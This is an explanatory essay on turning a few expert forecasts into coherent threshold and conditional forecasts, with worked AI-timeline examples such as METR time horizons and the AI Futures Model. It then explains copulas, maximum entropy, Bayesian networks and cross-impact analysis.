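| 128 hours | 50% | 82% | 94% |
| 256 hours | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| 512 hours | 12% | 40% | 66% |
| 1,024 hours | 6% | 26% | 50% |

These 15 threshold forecasts come from two quantiles and a starting value, and they cannot contradict one another.

The model also gives conditional forecasts. Suppose the record is still below 128 hours at month 12. The initial chance of that was 50%, and the initial chance of reaching 128 hours between months 12 and 18 was 82.3% − 50% = 32.3%. The chance of reaching 128 hours by month 18 is therefore now 32.3 ÷ 50, or about 65%, down from 82%.

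### Why one uncertain number is not enough

Two cells in the table describe the same event, because reaching 128 hours by month 12 and reaching 1,024 hours by month 24 both require a doubling time of at most 4 months. So if the record is 127 hours at month 12, the model's probability of reaching 1,024 hours by month 24 is zero. A single exact measurement at any time after month 0 would determine D, and therefore every later value. The individual threshold forecasts may be reasonable, but the conditional forecasts are far too confident, because one parameter determines when every threshold is reached.

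Adding noise partly fixes this. New models arrive at irregular intervals and land above or below the trend. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the trend reaches about 102 hours in month 12, so the simple model rules out 128 hours by then. If the record also scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling (another invented number), the chance of 128 hours is about 25%.

Measurement also adds noise. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), points out that METR's curve-fitting method can give a model a *shorter* time horizon when it gets better at some tasks. A simulation that adds fresh noise at each date should keep the highest value so far. Otherwise the simulated record could fall, and the level and date questions would no longer have the same answer.

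The growth rate may also change. Kokotajlo mentions assigning a yearly chance that new technical paradigms change the slope. In the invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance of a break at month 12, after which the doubling time is drawn again from the expert's distribution. If the record is exactly 128 hours at that point, the simple model makes 512 hours by month 24 certain and 2,048 hours impossible. With the possible break, the chance of 512 hours is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 82% = 96%, and the chance of 2,048 hours is 0.2 × 26% = 5%. Someone has to judge the size of the noise and the chance of a break, so a realistic trend model needs more anchors than the two used to fill the table.

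### Comparing derived forecasts with direct answers

One way to test a model is to ask people for its inputs, ask them separately about its output, and compare their answer with what the model calculates from their inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made this possible for Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model. That model estimates the chance that, by a given year, somebody could afford the computation needed to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It combines a distribution for the computation required with forecasts of computing prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms.

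Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes how the institute turned superforecasters' answers into inputs for Cotra's biological anchors model. The superforecasters' median forecasts for the cost of the largest AI experiment were $35 million by 2024 and about $300 million by 2050, which imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years. Cotra had assumed $1 billion in 2025 and a doubling time of 2.5 years. The superforecasters also expected computing prices to halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra had assumed 2.5. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, although their question covered only image classification. Nobody had asked them how much computation transformative AI would require, so the institute kept Cotra's distribution.

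Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the results with the superforecasters' direct answers about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| Year | Derived, with superforecasters' inputs | Derived, with Cotra's inputs | Direct answer about AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 8% | 1% |
| 2050 | 20% | 46% | 20.5% |
| 2100 | 61% | 78% | 74.8% |

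The match in 2050 is less impressive than it looks, because being able to afford the computation is a different event from Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the short run, when data or testing might delay it, and to understate the chance in the long run, when people might have found another way to build it. The direct answers are likewise lower than the derived ones in the short run and higher in the long run. The match also depends on using the median inputs. The derived chance for 2050 ranges from 7% with the superforecasters' most conservative inputs to 32% with their most aggressive.

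When superforecasters were asked directly about transformative AI in a survey after the tournament, their median forecast was a 3.75% chance by 2070. Cotra's model gives about 35% with superforecasters' inputs, and Hadshar reports that Epoch's model gives 53% with inputs from the same tournament. Some of the gap may come from the survey's definition of transformative AI, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters probably also disagreed with the models' assumptions.

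It isn't clear that the direct answers are better. The median superforecaster gave that same growth event a 3% chance by 2100, which is incoherent with the 3.75% by 2070 because the probability can't be lower by a later date. The inputs also have problems. By 2023, Epoch's estimate of how much computation a dollar buys was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval, and the most expensive training run had passed their median for 2024. The derived 20% for 2050 should not be reported as the superforecasters' view of transformative AI, because it combines their views on three inputs with Cotra's views on everything else.

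### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, uses a much more detailed trend model and lets its forecasters set the inputs. The model's main milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December 2025 version starts from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then slows the trend if computation and staff grow more slowly, and speeds it up as AI systems accelerate AI research.

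Each forecaster gives a distribution for each uncertain parameter. Some distributions are based on data, and the others are intuitive guesses. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every parameter, simulates the resulting path of AI progress, and records when that path reaches each milestone. The forecast for a milestone and date is the share of simulated paths that reach the milestone by then. The forecasts are coherent because they all come from the same set of paths.

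The shape of the trend has a very large effect. The forecasters prefer a *superexponential* trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, because they expect AI systems eventually to outperform people at tasks of any length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first doubling from 16 hours takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. At month 12 the horizon is about 167 hours, compared with 128 on an ordinary exponential trend. That gap is smaller than the half-doubling of noise assumed earlier, so a year of data might not distinguish the two trends. At month 40 the superexponential horizon is infinite, while the exponential one is about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

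With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, switching to an exponential trend delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that the parameter controlling the trend's shape can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

New data can also move the forecasts quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or some six months at the new rate. (By comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel medians of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030 imply a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three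 years.)

#### Replacing the time horizon

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters give uplift the most weight. Their simple version has three parameters and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

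Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the Automated Coder by less than four months. The estimate of today's uplift affects the date more. A survey of Anthropic's staff put it at 4, which would bring the Automated Coder forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would delay it to spring 2030. The uplift method avoids guessing the required horizon, but it depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure.

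The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

The forecasters also adjust the results for things the model leaves out. Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Changing only those two numbers would have left them inconsistent with the model's forecasts for later milestones. Halstead instead reweighted the simulated paths to match his new distribution. Taking "nearly 90%" as 90%, the paths that reach the milestone by 2030 get 60/70 of their original weight,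 and those that take until after 2035 get twice theirs. Forecasts for later milestones then change accordingly, and the set stays coherent. (Halstead also made separate adjustments to how fast progress would be after the Automated Coder.)

All of these forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. A planner who wants an unconditional date also has to estimate the chance that governments or companies slow progress down, and when the milestone would arrive if they did.

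#### A simpler model

METR counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, and Kwa built an alternative with eight that does not use the time horizon at all. In this model, the share of AI research that AI systems can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

ln(share ÷ (1 − share)) = v × ln(effective compute ÷ effective compute at which the share is half).

The parameter v describes how much automation increases as AI improves. Kwa assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, so raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

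A rough calculation gives a date close to 2032, the median in Kwa's simulations. Suppose AI systems could do a third of the research in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range. For the share to reach 99%, the left-hand side must rise from −0.69 to 4.60, so the logarithm of effective compute must rise by 5.29 × 2.85 = 15.1. Kwa's starting assumptions are that each year algorithms become 5 times as efficient and computation grows 2.6-fold, which together multiply effective compute by 13 and add about 2.6 to its logarithm. At that constant rate, the share reaches 99% in a little under six years, in late 2031. In the simulations, automation also speeds up research, and computation grows more slowly after 2029.

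Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. However, his parameters are educated guesses drawn partly from other timelines models, so the similar dates are not independent evidence. He wanted to test the model on pre-2026 data, but AI systems automated so little research before 2025 that such a test probably isn't feasible.

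## How do anchors yield a conditional forecast that nobody was asked for?

A planner with forecasts of two quantities may want to know what a surprising value of one would imply about the other. Take the longest time horizon at month 12. With the doubling times in the earlier invented example, it has a median of 128 hours and a 10% chance of passing about 609 hours. The other quantity is the annual revenue of a leading AI laboratory at the same date. An expert gives revenue a median of $100 billion and a 10% chance of passing $200 billion. The expert adds that if the horizon turns out above its median, revenue has a 70% chance of being above its own. (**All these numbers are invented.**)

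The expert never forecast how likely revenue is to exceed $200 billion if the horizon passes 609 hours, and the anchors do not determine that probability. Four standard ways of estimating it give 14%, 20%, 38% and 53%.

### What the rules of probability allow

The chance that two events both happen has a lower and an upper limit:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

These are the *Boole–Fréchet bounds*. The upper limit holds because two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit holds because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 100% must overlap.

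Dividing the limits on P(A and B) by P(B) gives limits on the chance of A if B happens. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) gives an example in which event *n* has a 50% chance and event *m* has a 60% chance. Out of 100 imagined futures, both happen in at least 10 and at most 50. The chance of *n* if *m* happens is between 10/60 and 50/60, or about 17% to 83%.

The limits are tight for likely events but useless for rare ones. If two events each have a 90% chance, each is at least 89% likely given the other. But a horizon above 609 hours and revenue above $200 billion each have a 10% chance, so the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 10%, and the planner's conditional forecast could be anything from 0 to 100%.

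The mathematician Bruno de Finetti extended the idea to any number of anchors. His theorem, as given in *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023), applies when a new event is added to events that already have coherent probabilities. The existing probabilities either fix the new event's probability exactly or allow it to take any value between two limits. *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* (2020) gives a version that covers conditional forecasts, whose possible values also form a single interval.

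Capotorti, Lad and Sanfilippo (2017), in *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions*, show how to compute the limits. Suppose one event has a 70% chance and another a 20% chance, and someone wants the chance that they turn out alike, with both happening or neither. The calculation goes as follows:

1. List every combination of outcomes. Here there are four: both, neither, and each event alone.
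2. Treat the probabilities of the combinations as unknowns that cannot be negative and must add up to 1.
3. Write each anchor as an equation. The 70% anchor makes "both" and "only the likelier event" add up to 0.7.
4. Find the smallest and largest values of "both" plus "neither" that satisfy the equations.

The last step is to solve a *linear programme*, a kind of problem that computers solve routinely. The answer is at least 10%, when the events never happen together, and at most 50%, when the less likely event happens only if the more likely one does.

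For the horizon and revenue, splitting each quantity at its median and at its 90% quantile gives nine combinations. The table shows one set of probabilities that gives the lowest possible answer to the planner's question and one that gives the highest. (The last column belongs to the method described next.)

| Horizon | Revenue | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
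| Above 609 hours | Above $200 billion | 0% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Above 609 hours | $100–200 billion | 10% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Above 609 hours | Below $100 billion | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 128–609 hours | Above $200 billion | 10% | 0% | 5.6% |
| 128–609 hours | $100–200 billion | 15% | 25% | 22.4% |
| 128–609 hours | Below $100 billion | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Below 128 hours | Above $200 billion | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Below 128 hours | $100–200 billion | 15% | 15% | 12% |
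| Below 128 hours | Below $100 billion | 35% | 35% | 35% |

All three columns are consistent with every anchor, including the 70%. That anchor describes only what happens above and below the medians, so the top tenths could coincide always or never.

An expert can narrow the interval without giving another number. If the expert agrees that a horizon above 609 hours would not make revenue above $200 billion less likely, the conditional forecast must be at least 10%. Capotorti and his colleagues use this kind of judgement in a medical problem. Three radiologists read the same X-ray for signs of asbestosis, and the majority decides. An earlier analysis had assumed that the three readings were independent given the patient's true condition. Capotorti and his colleagues assume only that the radiologists are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the one who dissents. This weaker assumption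 gives a range for the accuracy of the majority decision instead of a single figure.

A planner who reports the whole interval adds no assumptions, but an interval from 0 to 100% does not help with a decision. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* points out that de Finetti's theorem does not help with choosing a value within the interval.

### Maximum entropy

*Maximum entropy* is the rule of choosing, among the distributions that fit the anchors, the one that adds the least further information. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a list of possible outcomes with probabilities p, it is

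entropy = −Σ p × ln p,

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. With no anchors at all, the largest entropy comes from making every outcome equally likely. For a single quantity with a limited range and some known quantiles, maximum entropy spreads the probability evenly between each quantile and the next, as Save (2025), in *Decoupled Copula Models*, explains.

To apply the rule to two quantities, we measure each by its percentile, so that 128 hours and $100 billion both become 0.5, and 609 hours and $200 billion both become 0.9. All possible outcomes then lie in a square. The medians cut the square into quarters, and the expert's 70% fixes the probability of each quarter. Both quantities are above their medians with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, both are below with probability 35%, and each of the two mixed quarters has probability 15%.

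Maximum entropy spreads the probability evenly within each quarter. The top tenth of horizons is one fifth of the upper half, and the same goes for revenue, so

P(both in their top tenths) = 0.35 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.014.

Dividing by the 10% chance of a horizon above 609 hours gives 14%.

This is only slightly more than the 10% chance that revenue would exceed $200 billion if the two quantities were unrelated. It follows from assuming that revenue has a 30% chance of exceeding its median if the horizon is 127 hours, but a 70% chance whether the horizon is 129 hours or 5,000. Few experts who thought the quantities were related would believe that. Adding little information can also be incautious, because a planner who worries about extreme values occurring together would find 14% too low.

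The result also depends on the form of the anchor. Suppose the expert had given a correlation of 0.59 instead of the 70%, with both quantities rescaled to follow bell curves. Maximum entropy would then produce the bivariate normal distribution and an answer of 38%. The two anchors are equivalent under that distribution, but maximum entropy gives different answers for them.

### Choosing a copula

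Instead of leaving the square as flat as possible, an analyst can choose a copula to describe how the quantities move together. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, separates this choice from the marginal distributions. Let F₁(x) be the chance that the horizon is at most x, F₂(y) the chance that revenue is at most y, and F(x, y) the chance of both. Then there is a copula C for which

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y)).

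If both quantities vary continuously, only one copula fits their joint distribution. By the same theorem, combining any copula with any marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution. An expert can therefore revise the revenue forecast without changing the copula, and the forecasts stay coherent.

For yes/no events such as H and R the copula is not unique, but a table of their joint probabilities makes one unnecessary.

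Three common copulas are the Clayton, the Gaussian and the Gumbel. In the formulas that Save lists, u and v are the percentiles of the two quantities, and θ and ρ set the strength of the dependence:

- Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)
- Gaussian: C(u, v) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v))
- Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and Φ_ρ is the bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ.

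Each formula has one parameter, and the expert's 70% determines it. Both quantities are below their medians with probability 35%, so C(0.5, 0.5) must be 0.35. Once the parameter is known, the chance that both are in their top tenths is

1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + C(0.9, 0.9),

and dividing this by 0.1 gives the conditional forecast.

The Gumbel copula is the easiest to work out by hand. When u and v are equal, its formula simplifies to u^k, where k = 2^(1/θ). To match the anchor, 0.5^k must equal 0.35, so k = ln 0.35 ÷ ln 0.5 = 1.515. Then C(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9^1.515 = 0.8525, the chance that both quantities fall in their top tenths is 0.0525, and the conditional forecast is 53%. For the Gaussian, the earlier conversion formula gives a correlation of sin 36°, or about 0.59. The Clayton parameter has to satisfy 2^(θ+1) − 1 = 0.35^(−θ), which you can solve by computer or by trial and error.

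| Copula | Parameter | C(0.9, 0.9) | Revenue above $200 billion if the horizon passes 609 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | none | 0.814 | 14% |
| Clayton | θ = 1.31 | 0.820 | 20% |
| Gaussian | ρ = 0.59 | 0.838 | 38% |
| Gumbel | θ = 1.67 | 0.853 | 53% |

The values of C(0.9, 0.9) are close together, but the conditional forecasts are not, because the rare event they describe occupies a small corner of the square.

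### A second anchor

The copulas differ most in the tails. The next table compares them under other conditions. Each column gives the probability that revenue is in the stated part of its distribution if the horizon is in the same part of its own distribution.

| Copula | Top quarter | Top tenth | Top hundredth | Bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 35% | 14% | 1.4% | 14% |
| Clayton | 44% | 20% | 2.3% | 60% |
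| Gaussian | 53% | 38% | 18% | 38% |
| Gumbel | 59% | 53% | 49% | 31% |

A Clayton copula suits an expert who thinks that a collapse in investment would drag down both AI progress and revenue, but that extreme success in one could easily come without the other. A Gumbel copula suits an expert who thinks the opposite, perhaps because extremely capable systems would easily find buyers, while progress and revenue could each disappoint for many separate reasons. With a Gaussian copula, the dependence fades toward both extremes, so an analyst who chooses it out of habit is making an assumption about extreme outcomes that the expert may not share.

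Asking the expert the planner's original question, if there is time, would help the analyst choose. If the answer is 50%, the Gumbel copula fits best. That answer would also change other forecasts, such as the one for the top hundredth, which is 49% under the Gumbel and 18% under the Gaussian that the analyst might otherwise have used. An answer of 15% would instead point to maximum entropy or the Clayton, and a question about the bottom tenth would distinguish those two.

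Asking about the top quarter may be easier, because the expert does not have to imagine such unusual circumstances. But the Gaussian and Gumbel copulas differ by only six percentage points there, and few experts can judge a conditional probability that finely. The best question is probably far enough into the tail to distinguish the candidate copulas but ordinary enough for the expert to think about. If the answer falls between the values two copulas give, the analyst can use a more flexible family with a second parameter.

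### Drawing samples from the joint distribution

Most conditional forecasts cover less tidy regions than two top tenths. A planner might ask about revenue above $150 billion if the horizon is between 200 and 400 hours. Instead of solving a new formula for every such question, an analyst can have a computer draw many pairs of values from the joint distribution and count. With the Gaussian copula, each draw goes as follows:

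1. Draw two independent numbers, a and b, from a standard bell curve. Say they are 1.5 and 1.
2. Keep a and replace b with 0.59 × a + 0.81 × b, which is 1.69. (The 0.81 is √(1 − 0.59²), which keeps the spread of the new number at 1.)
3. Convert both to percentiles. Here they are about 93% and 95%.
4. Read off the horizon and the revenue at those percentiles. If revenue is lognormal, this draw gives about 876 hours and $250 billion.

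To answer the planner's question, we take the draws with a horizon above 609 hours and compute the share with revenue above $200 billion. Only about a tenth of the draws have a horizon that long, so 10,000 draws leave about 1,000 to count, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. We can use the same draws to answer any other question about the two quantities.

*Density forecast transformations* (Mogliani and Odendahl, 2024) applies this method to economic forecasts. Forecasters often produce a separate distribution for growth in each coming month or quarter. A distribution for the whole year also requires knowing how the errors are correlated, because a run of bad quarters is much worse than one bad quarter. Mogliani and Odendahl record the percentile of each past forecast at which the outcome fell, and use the correlations between those percentiles in a Gaussian copula.

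In a theoretical example where growth in one month has a correlation of 0.6 with growth in the next, allowing for this dependence improves a twelve-month forecast by about 7% on a score for the whole distribution and by about 15–18% on scores that emphasise the tails, compared with treating the months as independent. The method also did better on real data for US inflation and GDP growth. Those gains come from long records of monthly and quarterly outcomes. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasts of time horizons and AI revenue, so for now the correlation has to come from experts.

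The method could also join separate forecasts of the horizon at months 12 and 24, which the doubling-time model implied were perfectly correlated. Some draws would then have a lower horizon at month 24 than at month 12. This is impossible because the horizon is a record and can't fall, so the analyst would have to reject those draws or forecast the growth between the two dates instead.

### Three or more quantities

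A Gaussian copula for many quantities needs a correlation for every pair, and some sets of correlations are impossible. Suppose the expert gives a 70% chance that revenue and the horizon fall on the same side of their medians, and also 70% for the horizon and the share of research that AI systems do. Revenue and the research share are then each on the opposite side from the horizon in 30% of cases. They can be on opposite sides from each other in at most 60% of cases, so they must be on the same side in at least 40%. Their correlation therefore cannot be below sin(π × (0.4 − 0.5)), or −0.31.

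The more strongly two quantities correlate with a third, the narrower the range of possible correlations between them. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with the third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62.

A set of correlations is possible only if no weighted sum of the quantities has a negative variance. For example, three quantities that each have a variance of 1 cannot all be correlated at −0.6, because the variance of their sum would be 3 + 6 × (−0.6) = −0.6. With four or more quantities, checking every group of three isn't enough to establish that the condition holds, but software can check a table of any size. An expert who fills in 91 correlations for 14 quantities one at a time may well fail the check, even if each judgement is plausible on its own.

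*Vine copulas* avoid this problem by building the joint distribution out of pairs. With three quantities, the analyst might link the horizon to revenue, link the horizon to the research share, and then describe how revenue and the research share move together once the horizon is known. If all three links are Gaussian, any correlations strictly between −1 and 1 give a valid joint distribution. The links can also belong to different families, so one pair can have a Gumbel copula and another a Clayton. However, experts may find it hard to judge the links that are conditional on other quantities.

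Dependence is not always worth modelling in such detail. Save tested a model that used a copula to describe how experts' errors moved together, on 47 studies in which several experts had answered the same questions. Correcting each expert's systematic bias improved the combined forecasts, but modelling the dependence between experts added little. This result is a reason to check whether a simpler model would do as well, although dependence between experts is different from the link between a horizon and revenue.

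### Bayesian networks

A full joint distribution of ten yes/no events takes 1,023 numbers. Experts can avoid most of them by saying which events depend directly on which others. A *Bayesian network* records these judgements as a diagram, with an arrow into each event from those it depends on. For each event, experts then give one probability for every combination of outcomes of the events with arrows into it.

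An event with no incoming arrows needs one number, an event with one arrow needs two numbers, and an event with two arrows needs four. If the first of the ten events has no incoming arrows, the second has one, and each of the other eight has two, the network needs 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35 numbers. If the events form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the network needs 19.

The earlier example had a 60% chance of H (a horizon of at least 100 hours by the end of 2028), with R (AI systems doing most of the research at some leading company by the end of 2029) having a 50% chance if H happens and 10% if it does not. Add a third event, L, in which some country requires a licence to train the most capable AI models by the end of 2030. The expert gives L a 40% chance if R happens and 10% if it does not. (**These numbers are invented as well.**)

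Nobody asked how likely L is if H happens. If the network is a chain from H to R to L, the answer is

P(L if H) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%.

Without H, the chance of L is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 13%. The network also gives the chance of H given L. The overall chance of L is 20.2%, and the chance that both H and L happen is 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%, so if L happens, the chance that H happened is 15 ÷ 20.2, or about 74%.

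The chain has no arrow between H and L, which means it assumes that once someone knows whether R happened, learning about H should not change their forecast of L. Without this assumption, the five numbers allow the chance of L given H to be anywhere from 16% to 34%. With it, the chance is 25%. The arrow may belong there, since a striking result on a time-horizon test could alarm legislators whether or not any company had automated its research. To check, the researcher can ask the expert to suppose that R happens, and then ask whether also learning that H happened would change their forecast of L. If it would, the network needs the extra arrow, and L needs four numbers instead of two.

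People usually find it easiest to draw the arrows from causes to effects, because a well-chosen cause often explains why two of its effects tend to occur together. For example, a surge of investment could cause both H and R, as discussed earlier. Adding investment as a separate event with arrows to H and R would let a planner see how much of their connection it accounts for. The arrows need not represent causes, though, and different diagrams can describe the same joint distribution.

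### Mixing a few scenarios

An analyst can also describe a few mutually exclusive scenarios and ask for the chance of each event in each one. If the events are unrelated within a scenario, the chance of A if B happens is

P(A if B) = Σ P(s) P(A if s) P(B if s) ÷ Σ P(s) P(B if s),

with both sums running over the scenarios s. Three scenarios and ten events need 2 + 3 × 10 = 32 numbers: two for the scenarios' own probabilities, since the third follows, and ten for the events in each scenario.

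Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fast scenario, in which the horizon has a 40% chance of passing 609 hours and revenue has a 40% chance of passing $200 billion. Otherwise, each has a 2.5% chance. Each event then has the required overall probability of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 10%. If the events are independent within each scenario, the probability that both happen is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 3.25%. The probability of one event given the other is therefore 3.25% / 10% = 32.5%.

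This mixture fits the 10% anchors but cannot fit the expert's 70%. Even if both quantities were certain to beat their medians in the fast scenario, revenue would have only a 62.5% chance of beating its median if the horizon beat its own. Adding a third scenario, in which progress and revenue both stall, could make the two quantities dependent enough to fit the 70%. An analyst who uses two scenarios because they make a clear story may therefore understate how closely the quantities move together.

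A practical advantage of scenarios is that the answers for one do not constrain the answers for another. *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* shows that if an event A is logically independent of two incompatible suppositions, any probabilities for A under the two are coherent together. An expert can therefore give A 40% in one scenario and 2.5% in the other, or the reverse, and the answers can become incoherent only if the expert also gives an overall probability.

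### Cross-impact matrices

Forecasters used links between events to derive answers long before they had Bayesian networks. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised *cross-impact analysis* in 1966 and first used it in Future, a board game that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away. Each card named an event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to see whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it raised or lowered the probabilities of the other events.

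Two years later, Gordon and a colleague turned the game into a computer program. In the version Gordon describes, experts give each event an initial probability and then fill in a *cross-impact matrix*, a grid that shows what each event's probability would become if each of the others happened. The program picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, and adjusts the odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability) of the remaining events. It continues until it has decided every event, then repeats the process many times and counts how often each event happened.

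In one of Gordon's examples, event 1 has an initial chance of 25%, which would rise to 60% if event 2 happened and fall to 15% if event 3 happened. The odds of event 1 start at 1 to 3. Event 2 multiplies them by 4.5, and event 3 multiplies them by about 0.53. If both happen, the odds are ⅓ × 4.5 × 0.53 = 0.79, a probability of 44%. No expert gave this forecast, and it assumes that the effects multiply, although event 3 might matter much more, or not at all, once event 2 has happened. Gordon acknowledges that real interactions may involve three or more events and that asking experts about them would take far more work.

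Planners can use the matrix to test policies. In an example about the chemical industry, Gordon sets the chance that computers take over much of chemical research to 100% and reruns the program. The chance of declining returns on conventional research falls from 20% to 13%. This comparison assumes that the matrix describes causes.

#### Getting one joint distribution out of the matrix

Gordon's method checks each conditional probability against the Boole–Fréchet bounds, but a matrix can pass this test and still be incoherent. In the same example, event 1 has a 25% chance, or 60% if event 2 happens, and event 2 has a 40% chance, or 50% if event 1 happens. The chance of both events is then 0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5% if calculated from event 1, but 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% if calculated from event 2. Perhaps the experts meant "if event 1 happens first", but then the numbers aren't ordinary conditional probabilities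 and can't be used to fill in a table like the one for H and R.

Later versions stayed closer to the rules of probability. The SMIC method of 1974 asked experts for the chance of each event both if another happened and if it did not. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, ask how many times likelier one event becomes if another happens:

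multiplier = P(A if B) ÷ P(A).

Swapping A and B gives the same multiplier. In the earlier example, H raises the chance of R from 34% to 50%, and R raises the chance of H from 60% to about 88%. Both chances are multiplied by 1.47. An expert therefore has to judge each pair only once, and the contradiction in Gordon's matrix can't arise.

Roponen and Salo applied their method to the future of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces, using 11 factors with three possible outcomes each, such as whether printing costs would fall by up to 50%, by 50–90% or by more than 90%. One set of answers was contradictory. It implied that stable growth in the industry would make one of the cost outcomes more likely and leave the other two as likely as before, which is impossible because the three probabilities must always add up to 100%.

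When it gets such answers, the software looks for a joint distribution that keeps the stated probability of each outcome and comes as close as possible to the stated multipliers. It can also list the answers that this distribution changes most, so the experts can reconsider just those.

The 11 factors form 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations. The researchers could not fit them all at once because their computers ran out of memory at tens of thousands. Instead, they added one factor at a time and used the experts' judgements about which factors were irrelevant to each other. A laptop then finished the calculation in 3.9 seconds. The resulting Bayesian network gave a 41% chance that 3D printing would not play a great role in the military's supply of spare parts in either peace or crisis. The order in which the analyst adds the factors can matter when the experts' answers conflict, since later factors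 cannot change what the software has already calculated for earlier ones.

Even a full set of multipliers does not determine a unique joint distribution, because multipliers for pairs of factors don't specify how three or more factors combine. Roponen and Salo's software starts from equal probabilities and tends to end up near them, which resembles maximum entropy. Roponen and Salo also suggest searching the other distributions that fit equally well for the one that makes a particular combination most likely. A planner could use that search to see whether an important forecast comes from the experts or from the software's starting point.

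The oldest complaint about cross-impact analysis is that it takes too much labour. A matrix for 10 events needs 90 conditional probabilities and one for 40 needs 1,560, and Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." He also notes that nobody had shown that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones. FutureSearch, a company whose AI agents make forecasts, says in *The shared world model behind every forecast* that a shortage of expert time has held back both cross-impact matrices and Bayesian networks. The company's forecaster itself looks for the factors behind thousands of related questions and revises the links as events unfold.

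### Forecasts written as functions

All of these methods end in a rule that takes a question and returns a probability. A forecaster can publish the rule instead of a list of its answers. For the doubling-time example, the chance that the horizon reaches L hours within t months is

P(L, t) = Φ((ln(t ÷ log₂(L ÷ 16)) − ln 4) ÷ 0.437),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. This one line replaces a table of threshold forecasts of any size, as long as L is above the starting value of 16 hours.

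A function can take a condition as an input too. If z is the number of standard deviations by which the horizon ends up above its median on the bell-curve scale, the Gaussian copula gives

P(revenue above $200 billion if z) = 1 − Φ((1.28 − 0.59z) ÷ 0.81).

The forecast is about 6% if the horizon at month 12 is exactly 128 hours (z = 0) and about 26% if it is exactly 609 hours (z = 1.28). The earlier 38% is higher because it covers every horizon above 609 hours, including much longer ones. A planner can put a new measurement into the function without going back to the expert.

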